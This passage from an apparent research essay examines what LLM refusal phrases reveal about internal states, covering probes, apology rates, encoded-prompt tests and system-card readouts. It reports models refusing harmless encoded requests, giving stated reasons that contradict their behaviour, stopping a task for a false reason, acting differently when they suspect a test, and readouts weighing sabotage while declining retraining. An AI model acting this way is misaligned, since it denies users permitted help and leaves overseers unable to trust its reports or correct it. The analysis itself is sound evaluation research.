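Some of the overlap may come from the prompts. A model probably knows neither Sarah Johnson's number nor Zane Carter's, so it could truthfully decline both requests for lack of information. This problem affects only some of the 20 topics, which also include forged documents and cheating in exams. A second set of 125 matched examples, adapted from XSTest, gave a similar peak cosine of 0.76 in Qwen3.5-9B.

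The measured overlap also depends on which type of refusal a probe is trained on. Probes trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls were 80 to 86 percent accurate on the knowledge prompts, but those trained on the knowledge prompts were only 58 to 63 percent accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50 percent.

Part of this gap arises because safety prompts are harder to classify. In Llama, a probe trained and tested on knowledge prompts was 94.7 percent accurate, compared with 81.8 percent for safety prompts. Difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the safety probe kept 78 percent of the possible gain over guessing when tested on knowledge prompts, while the knowledge probe kept only 28 percent when tested on safety prompts.

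The researchers infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component and knowledge refusals more on signals of their own. The knowledge probe may also have learned to recognise invented names, which would help little with requests about real people. Still, the hidden states behind a "don't know" refusal contain something largely missing from those behind safety refusals, which gives some support for taking the words literally. It is much less safe to infer that a model knows the answer because it gives one, since models also answer many questions that have no valid answer.

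### Commit, then specify

The researchers propose that a model refuses in two stages, which they call "commit-then-specify". A shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers specify whether the reason is missing knowledge or a rule.

Their main evidence is a reading along the knowledge-specific direction from the final layer. This reading stayed near zero through most of the network for both types of refusal, then became positive for knowledge refusals and negative for safety refusals in the last few layers. They also used the output head to see which words the difference between the two directions favours. In the further-trained Llama, the knowledge end favoured words such as "based" and "presently", and the safety end favoured "legal", "illegal" and "privacy".

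The opposite signs in the final layer follow from the method. When two directions of equal length are split around their midpoint, the leftover parts always point in exactly opposite ways. The knowledge-specific and safety-specific directions are these leftover parts, so their readings must have opposite signs in the layer used to define them.

The late timing is more informative because the readings could have separated earlier. The researchers found the same late separation when they defined the line from other layers. But they didn't adjust the readings for the length of the hidden states, which usually grows through a network, so a difference that was present all along could look larger at the end.

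The "then" in "then specify" refers to later layers in a single pass, since the study took all these readings at the last token of the prompt. Both stages, the refusal and the choice of reason, come before the model writes its first word.

A probe trained to tell the two types of refusal apart also did better than one trained on shuffled labels at every layer, including the early ones, with an AUROC about 0.11 higher. This signal is weak and may partly reflect the wording of the prompts. But each refused prompt differs from its control mainly in the detail that makes it unknown or unsafe. The model must represent that detail in some form to refuse one and answer the other, so at least some of the grounds for refusing must be present when it commits to refusing.

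The model may therefore select the reason in later layers, or the reason may only become easier to read there, and the results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. The steering experiments don't show which is correct. Adding the type-specific directions at an earlier layer changed the stated reasons in the published examples, but the added vector could have passed through the residual stream and taken effect near the end. A better test would swap the type-specific part of the hidden state between matched knowledge and safety prompts, one layer at a time. If a swap halfway through the network no longer changed the stated reason, the model would have selected it by that layer.

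### Apologies as house style

The word "sorry" seems to accompany refusals in general. In the further-trained Llama, the direction shared by both types of refusal favours "sorry" and "regret" and suppresses "yes", "sure" and "certainly". Kazei found that in Qwen3-1.7B, a feature that favours apologies can be active without the model producing an apology.

Models vary widely in how often they apologise when they refuse. Li and colleagues gave each model the same 200 harmful prompts and counted the refusals that contained an apology or an expression of regret.

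| Model | Refusals with an apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 0% |

The simplest explanation for the apologies is house style. GPT-5.3 refused more of the prompts than GPT-4o did but almost never apologised, so a model can refuse without saying sorry. GPT-4o's apologies were also formulaic. Of its refusals that gave no reason, 72 percent were exactly "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 70B usually wrote the same sentence without the apology. OpenAI's published guidance has also asked for a brief apology in refusals, so at least some of the apologies were by design.

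Apologies also varied somewhat with the request and were most common in responses about suicide and self-harm. Li and colleagues define the category broadly, including "unfortunately" and "I'm afraid". One of their coding examples begins "I'm sorry to hear that you're struggling", which expresses sympathy and doesn't apologise for refusing. Responses like this may partly explain the higher rate.

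Li and colleagues studied only text, so their counts can't show whether any internal state resembling regret accompanies the word "sorry". Newer models also have different hidden states, so a fall in apologies could reflect more than a change of style. Researchers could test this by using unrelated text, such as stories about breaking a friend's vase, to find a direction for regret in the model, and then ablating that direction while the model refuses. If the apologies disappeared but the refusals remained, "sorry" would depend on something more specific than a habit of declining politely.

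### Reasons that don't fit the behaviour

Models also give more detailed reasons for refusing, and an observer can sometimes check these from behaviour alone. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked commercial models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The prompt contained the text, so the task required no knowledge of the subject.

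GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of these requests and cited length in 69.8 percent of its refusals. For example, it declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, calling the passage sensitive and too long to repeat in practice. The page was longer than about 97 percent of the others, but GPT-4.1 repeated longer pages more than 380 times in the audit.

This makes it doubtful that length fully explains the refusals, though it may have contributed. Chance may play a part too. When Dai and colleagues ran a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused it 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in their regular monitoring. They also shortened the pages that GPT-4.1 had refused as too long. Some of the requests then succeeded, which suggests that length mattered, but GPT-4.1 refused others again and still cited length.

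Other stated reasons were inconsistent as well. The GPT models sometimes cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying with attribution. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page about "tech bros", saying it couldn't verify recent claims about real people, but it repeated many other pages that described events after its training data ended. GPT-5 may have been unable to verify the claims, but it didn't need to verify them to copy the text.

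DeepSeek's chatbot refused to copy about 31 percent of pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5. Its English refusals included the phrase "beyond my current scope", although copying a page about Chinese politics takes no more skill than copying another page of the same length. Many of DeepSeek's refusals arrived as error codes, so a separate filter may have produced some of them.

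A claimed lack of evidence can be equally unreliable. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models for critical opinions about real institutions. For 53 of the 60 questions, the refusals were based on the limits of what the model could know or judge. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3 percent of the time when asked directly, but 65.8 percent after refusing a more extreme version of the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. The earlier exchange gave the models no new evidence about the institutions, so a lack of evidence can't explain either change.

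Refusals often end with an offer of other help, which is in effect a rough forecast of what the model will do next. In Jordan's experiments, models were more likely to answer a follow-up question if their refusal had offered help that covered it. But the offer had no predictive value after Jordan controlled for what the user was asking for and whether the model had really refused the first request. When users asked for usable material, such as instructions or code, a matching offer didn't turn any refusals into answers, though there were few such cases.

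## When can an observer rely on a refusal phrase?

A refusal phrase is evidence about a model's internal state, and its strength depends on how much more often it appears when the refusal signal is present than when it is absent. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. If $W$ stands for refusal wording and $S$ for the internal signal,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(W \mid S)}{P(W \mid \text{no } S)}$$

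The odds of the signal after seeing the phrase equal this ratio times the odds before seeing it. If the ratio is 1, seeing the phrase does not change the odds.

### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, the signal is present in 20 percent of responses, and the phrase appears in 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. The phrase is therefore 19 times as likely when the signal is present. Seeing the phrase raises the odds that the signal is present from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 4.75, a probability of about 83 percent. Out of 1,000 responses, 190 would have both the phrase and the signal, and 40 would have the phrase alone.

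Now suppose the phrase appears in 50 percent of the cases without the signal, or 400 responses, because a template supplies it or an experimenter forces it. The ratio drops to 1.9, and seeing the phrase raises the probability of the signal only to about 32 percent. Similarly, "sorry" is weaker evidence of regret when someone apologises out of habit. A missing phrase would still be informative, since only 10 of the 410 responses without it would have the signal.

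The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If the signal were present in only 2 percent of cases, a phrase with a ratio of 19 would raise the probability to 28 percent. An observer who calculates the 83 percent figure from dangerous test prompts and applies it to everyday conversations will be far too confident.

### How one sentence can make refusals uninformative

Studies rarely report how often refusal wording appears with and without an internal signal, but it is easier to estimate how strongly a refusal indicates that the request was harmful, because this requires only text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent each request in plain text and in an encoded form, which replaced many letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and began with a sentence announcing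 the encoding. Dividing the refusal rate for harmful requests by the rate for harmless ones gives the likelihood ratio.

| Model | Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | Ratio | Encoded: harmful / harmless refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 9.2 | 99% / 99% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 8.4 | 91% / 30% | 3.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 5.9 | 93% / 48% | 1.9 |
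| Mistral 7B | 38% / 1% | 38 | 91% / 63% | 1.4 |

If 20 percent of requests were harmful, a refusal from Llama would raise the probability that the request is harmful to 70 percent in plain text, but leave it at 20 percent under the encoding. Mistral refuses the fewest harmful requests in plain text, yet its refusals may be the best evidence of harm because it almost never refuses harmless requests. However, its ratio of 38 depends on a single refused harmless request, so the true value could be much lower.

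In Llama, refusals became less informative mostly because of the announcement. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put the same announcement before unencoded text, Llama refused 83 percent of the harmless requests. The announcement hardly affected Qwen, which refused 12 percent. A different encoding, based on bold mathematical letters, left Qwen's refusals about as informative as in plain text. How strongly a refusal counts as evidence therefore depends on the model and the form of the request, so an observer can't apply a ratio from one setting to another without checking it.

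A judge model labelled the refusals in these figures, and it also counted responses that only repeated the request or were unrelated to it. Two other models checked a sample and classified roughly half or more of the "refusals" that way. For the Cyrillic encoding, excluding the responses that repeated the request barely changed the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. But the ratios still don't measure use of the words "I can't".

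### A user who sees one response

A refusal phrase at the start of a response may be followed by an answer, so the most useful check for an observer who sees only one response is to read all of it. If the rest contains nothing useful, the observer can conclude that the system declined this request, as worded, on this occasion. The phrase is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability to answer or that the request was dangerous.

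Rephrasing a refused request can help show whether the model is able to answer and what triggered the refusal. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process but explains how to stop a running Python program, it had the ability, and the word "kill" probably triggered the refusal. If it refuses both versions, the user learns less, because a lack of ability and a firm policy would produce the same result. When a model answers a factual question only after rephrasing, the answer needs checking because the model may have made it up.

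It also helps to check whether another part of the system intervened. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When one flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older Claude model responds instead, and the app shows which model responded. Developers using the API get a blocked request with a category for the refusal. In such cases, the refusal is evidence about the classifier rather than about Fable 5.

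### An evaluator who sees many responses

An evaluator with hundreds of full responses can estimate how well a phrase predicts that the response actually refuses, and how well a refusal predicts that the request was harmful. The second estimate requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Many safety benchmarks for encoded prompts contain only harmful requests, so their results can't show whether a model recognises harm or refuses every request written in an unusual format.

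This can also hide improvements. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three successive stages of safety training in Tülu 3 on the same encoded requests. The refusal rate fell from 99 to 94 percent on harmful requests, a change small enough to be due to chance, and from 79 to 48 percent on harmless ones. The model had become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but an evaluator who counted refusals only on harmful requests would have seen no progress, or a slight decline.

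The evaluator also needs to label a response's content separately from its wording. In tests for *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts for ethical reasoning, Anthropic's models often responded to unsafe prompts by directing the user to support services, without a standard refusal. An automatic classifier coded these responses as engagement, although they didn't provide the harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds the opposite mistake, where refusal wording can lead automated safety judges to overlook harmful content.

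Once the labels are sound, the most useful check for an evaluator is resampling. A refusal rate of 50 percent could mean that a model always refuses half the prompts or refuses every prompt half the time, and only repeated responses to the same prompt can distinguish the two. Repeated runs are needed even with greedy decoding. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran such tests, only 12 to 58 percent of responses were identical, because small rounding differences changed a token and the rest of the text diverged. The refusal label changed in only 1.0 to 4.3 percent of cases. The decision to refuse was much more stable than its wording in these tests, so an exact phrase is a poor basis for comparing runs.

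An evaluator could also use paraphrases to test whether refusal depends on the meaning of a request or its wording. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) offers a suitable design, with 300 requests at five levels of harm and two paraphrases of each. A model first predicts whether it will refuse a request. It then receives the request again in a fresh conversation, because a model that has just predicted a refusal might refuse just to be consistent. The paper classifies each response on a four-step scale from full refusal to full compliance.

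### A developer who can read activations

Instead of inferring the internal signal from the phrase, a developer can look for cases where the two disagree. The most helpful check is a validated probe, one whose readings the developer has already tested on new prompts and against simpler explanations.

Internal readings can also show which state a phrase is evidence for. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used a method that turns internal signals into words to study a medical model's handling of 20 overtly unsafe clinical requests. The model refused 14 and complied with 6. While the model processed the requests, safety concerns appeared in the readings for both groups, but refusal language appeared in only 5 of the 14 refused cases. Once the model was generating its response, the readings contained refusal language in all 14 refused cases and in none of the 6 others.

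In this small sample, refusal wording was strong evidence of an internal refusal stance, but its absence was no evidence that the model had failed to detect the danger. Part of this result follows from the method, because a response that counts as a refusal will nearly always contain refusal language, and a reading taken during the response may reflect the words the model is writing. Zero out of 6 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 40 percent.

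### What a sound mismatch study needs

To show that a model complies with some requests while its refusal signal is high, a developer first needs to label the wording and substance of every response and rule out measurement errors, such as reading the wrong layer or token.

The study also needs a prompt-only baseline, like those that Kazei used. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of how models prioritise competing values, uses two demanding baselines. One is a text classifier that is given the request and the same part of the response as the internal readout. The other is based on how often the model's other responses to the same prompt broke the rule. A readout that beats the second baseline detects something that varies between responses to the same prompt, so it can't just be responding to how difficult the prompt is.

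Matched harmless controls prevent the probe from learning the subject of the requests, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose harmless requests on the same themes as their harmful ones. Without such controls, the simplest methods can go wrong. Kazei found that the difference between the average hidden states for refusals and wrong answers reflected the topic of the question and how recent it was, while a trained probe responded mainly to the style of the opener.

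The developer then has to test the probe on data not used to build it. This means holding out each test request along with all its paraphrases, translations and encoded versions. The developer also has to choose thresholds and layers without looking at the test set.

A causal test shows whether the signal affects the response. It needs random directions of the same length for comparison, and it should show that the intervention does not change unrelated behaviour. Epifantsev and colleagues checked that removing their refusal direction lowered refusals of ordinary harmful requests and that adding it raised them. Removing it during multiple-choice questions hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, which makes it less likely that the direction affected refusal merely by damaging the model.

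Some models refuse too rarely for researchers to compute a refusal direction. *Constitutional Value Potentials* computed one for Qwen2.5-7B from 434 refusals, but could not for a Mistral model that refused in only 5 of 15,160 responses.

### A probe that failed the standard

Zhang, Xu and colleagues wanted to know why refusals stopped tracking harm under the encoding. The model might no longer represent the harm, or it might represent the harm without using that representation. The first problem calls for more or better safety training data, while the second calls for fixing how the model uses what it already represents.

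A harm direction computed from the plain-text requests separated the harmful encoded versions from the harmless ones almost perfectly in all four models. This looked like good evidence that the information about harm was intact, even in Llama, which refused harmful and harmless encoded requests equally often.

However, the encoded requests were the same 200 requests the researchers had used to compute the direction. If a model can decode a request, the hidden state for the encoded version will be close to the one for the plain version. A direction fitted to put a particular request on the harmful side will therefore put its encoded version there too, without detecting harm in it. When the researchers held requests out, the AUROC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and each model's result was lower than its result for held-out requests in plain text. They withdrew the finding.

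The analysis had passed other checks. Its harmless requests matched the harmful ones by theme, and its results beat those from randomly shuffled labels. The researchers had also set a minimum score using encodings that the models couldn't read. That check missed the problem because the hidden state for unreadable text isn't close to the one for the plain-text version, so the leak was weakest where they had set the minimum.

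The probe could also have used simpler clues. The harmful requests were longer on average (86 characters against 74), and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654, which is within the range of the corrected results. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no causal test. The lower scores on held-out requests suggest that the encoding degraded the model's representation of harm, but the researchers decline to draw that conclusion from 100 requests of each kind.

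The withdrawal doesn't affect the behavioural results, because they don't depend on the probe. We still don't know whether these models detected the harm in encoded requests. A study that stopped at the first, nearly perfect score would have reported a mismatch without demonstrating it.

### Developers' readings of their own models

Outsiders can't probe the internal states of closed models, so evidence about those states has to come from the developers. Three system cards, the safety documents Anthropic publishes with its models, report internal readings from 2026. The readings come from a natural language autoencoder, which translates a hidden state into a short description.

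The June card, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, contains the clearest example of such a reading alongside a refusal. Anthropic wrote the start of a response in which Mythos 5 recited a fictional manual for breaking into computer systems. Mythos 5 continued briefly, then declined to go on. Its text didn't mention a test, but the readouts included "My best guess is you're testing whether I'll comply." Anthropic writes that it can't determine whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal.

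In another case, Mythos 5 had to search a knowledge base exhaustively. It made one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. The readouts described a token budget about to run out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. If the readouts are accurate, the model stopped because of a mistake about its remaining tokens, not for the reason it gave.

The July card, for Claude Opus 5, reports cases where readouts described a user or scenario as manipulative but the visible text did not. It also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 5 partly refused to help with AI safety research in 11.1 percent of cases. The institute used no external classifiers, so the partial refusals came from the model, but the card gives no internal readings for them.

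Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists a behaviour called "Knowingly failing a refusal evaluation". The readouts suggest that the model believed its environment was fake and that it was being tested on whether it would refuse. It then complied. This resembles complying despite a reason to refuse, but the readouts concern the model's belief that it was being tested, and the card doesn't report a refusal signal.

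The readouts may also be wrong. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can hallucinate, and that a description may show only that the model associates its situation with an idea. For example, when Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to a form of retraining, the readouts described weighing sabotage. Anthropic cautions against treating this as the model's real position, because the conversation was already about autonomy and objections to retraining.

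None of these analyses gives the numbers needed for a likelihood ratio. The July and September readings come mostly from transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, and from early versions of the models. Calculating the ratio would require a random sample of refusals and ordinary answers from the released model, with a refusal reading for each. It would also help to know how often the readouts are wrong and whether changing the signal changes the response.

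Anthropic already uses suitable methods to study a different question, whether Mythos 5 represents the presence of a grader during training. It checked the readouts against separately built vectors and then steered the model. It also prepared a control vector from two sentences about a train, one arriving at a station and one leaving. A similar study of refusals could show whether the results from small open-weight models also hold for a leading commercial model.

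### Does the cause matter if the phrase predicts behaviour?

One could object that this internal evidence is unnecessary. A user who reads "I can't help with that" wants to know whether the model will help, and an evaluator can measure how often it does after saying this. If the phrase predicts the outcome 98 percent of the time, the user can rely on it without knowing the hidden states.

A user can mostly rely on a refusal phrase. Howard and colleagues found that the models they tested rarely went on to answer after opening with a stock refusal phrase. A user who can read the whole response would learn little more from a probe of the model's internal refusal signal.

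People who monitor or audit a model also need to know why it refuses, because a prediction can fail when conditions change. An auditor who tested Llama only in plain text would conclude that its refusals track harm well, but this wouldn't hold for requests that include a sentence announcing an encoding. Likewise, if a model refuses because it recognises a test, its refusal rate in an audit may not hold for real users. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Mythos 5 refused to continue the manual because it recognised a test.

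An observer can sometimes find the cause of a refusal without access to activations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues traced most of Llama's extra refusals to the announcement by changing one part of the prompt at a time and counting refusals. But this method couldn't show whether Llama still represented the harm in encoded requests, because a model that represents the harm but doesn't use that information could refuse at the same rate as one that doesn't represent it.
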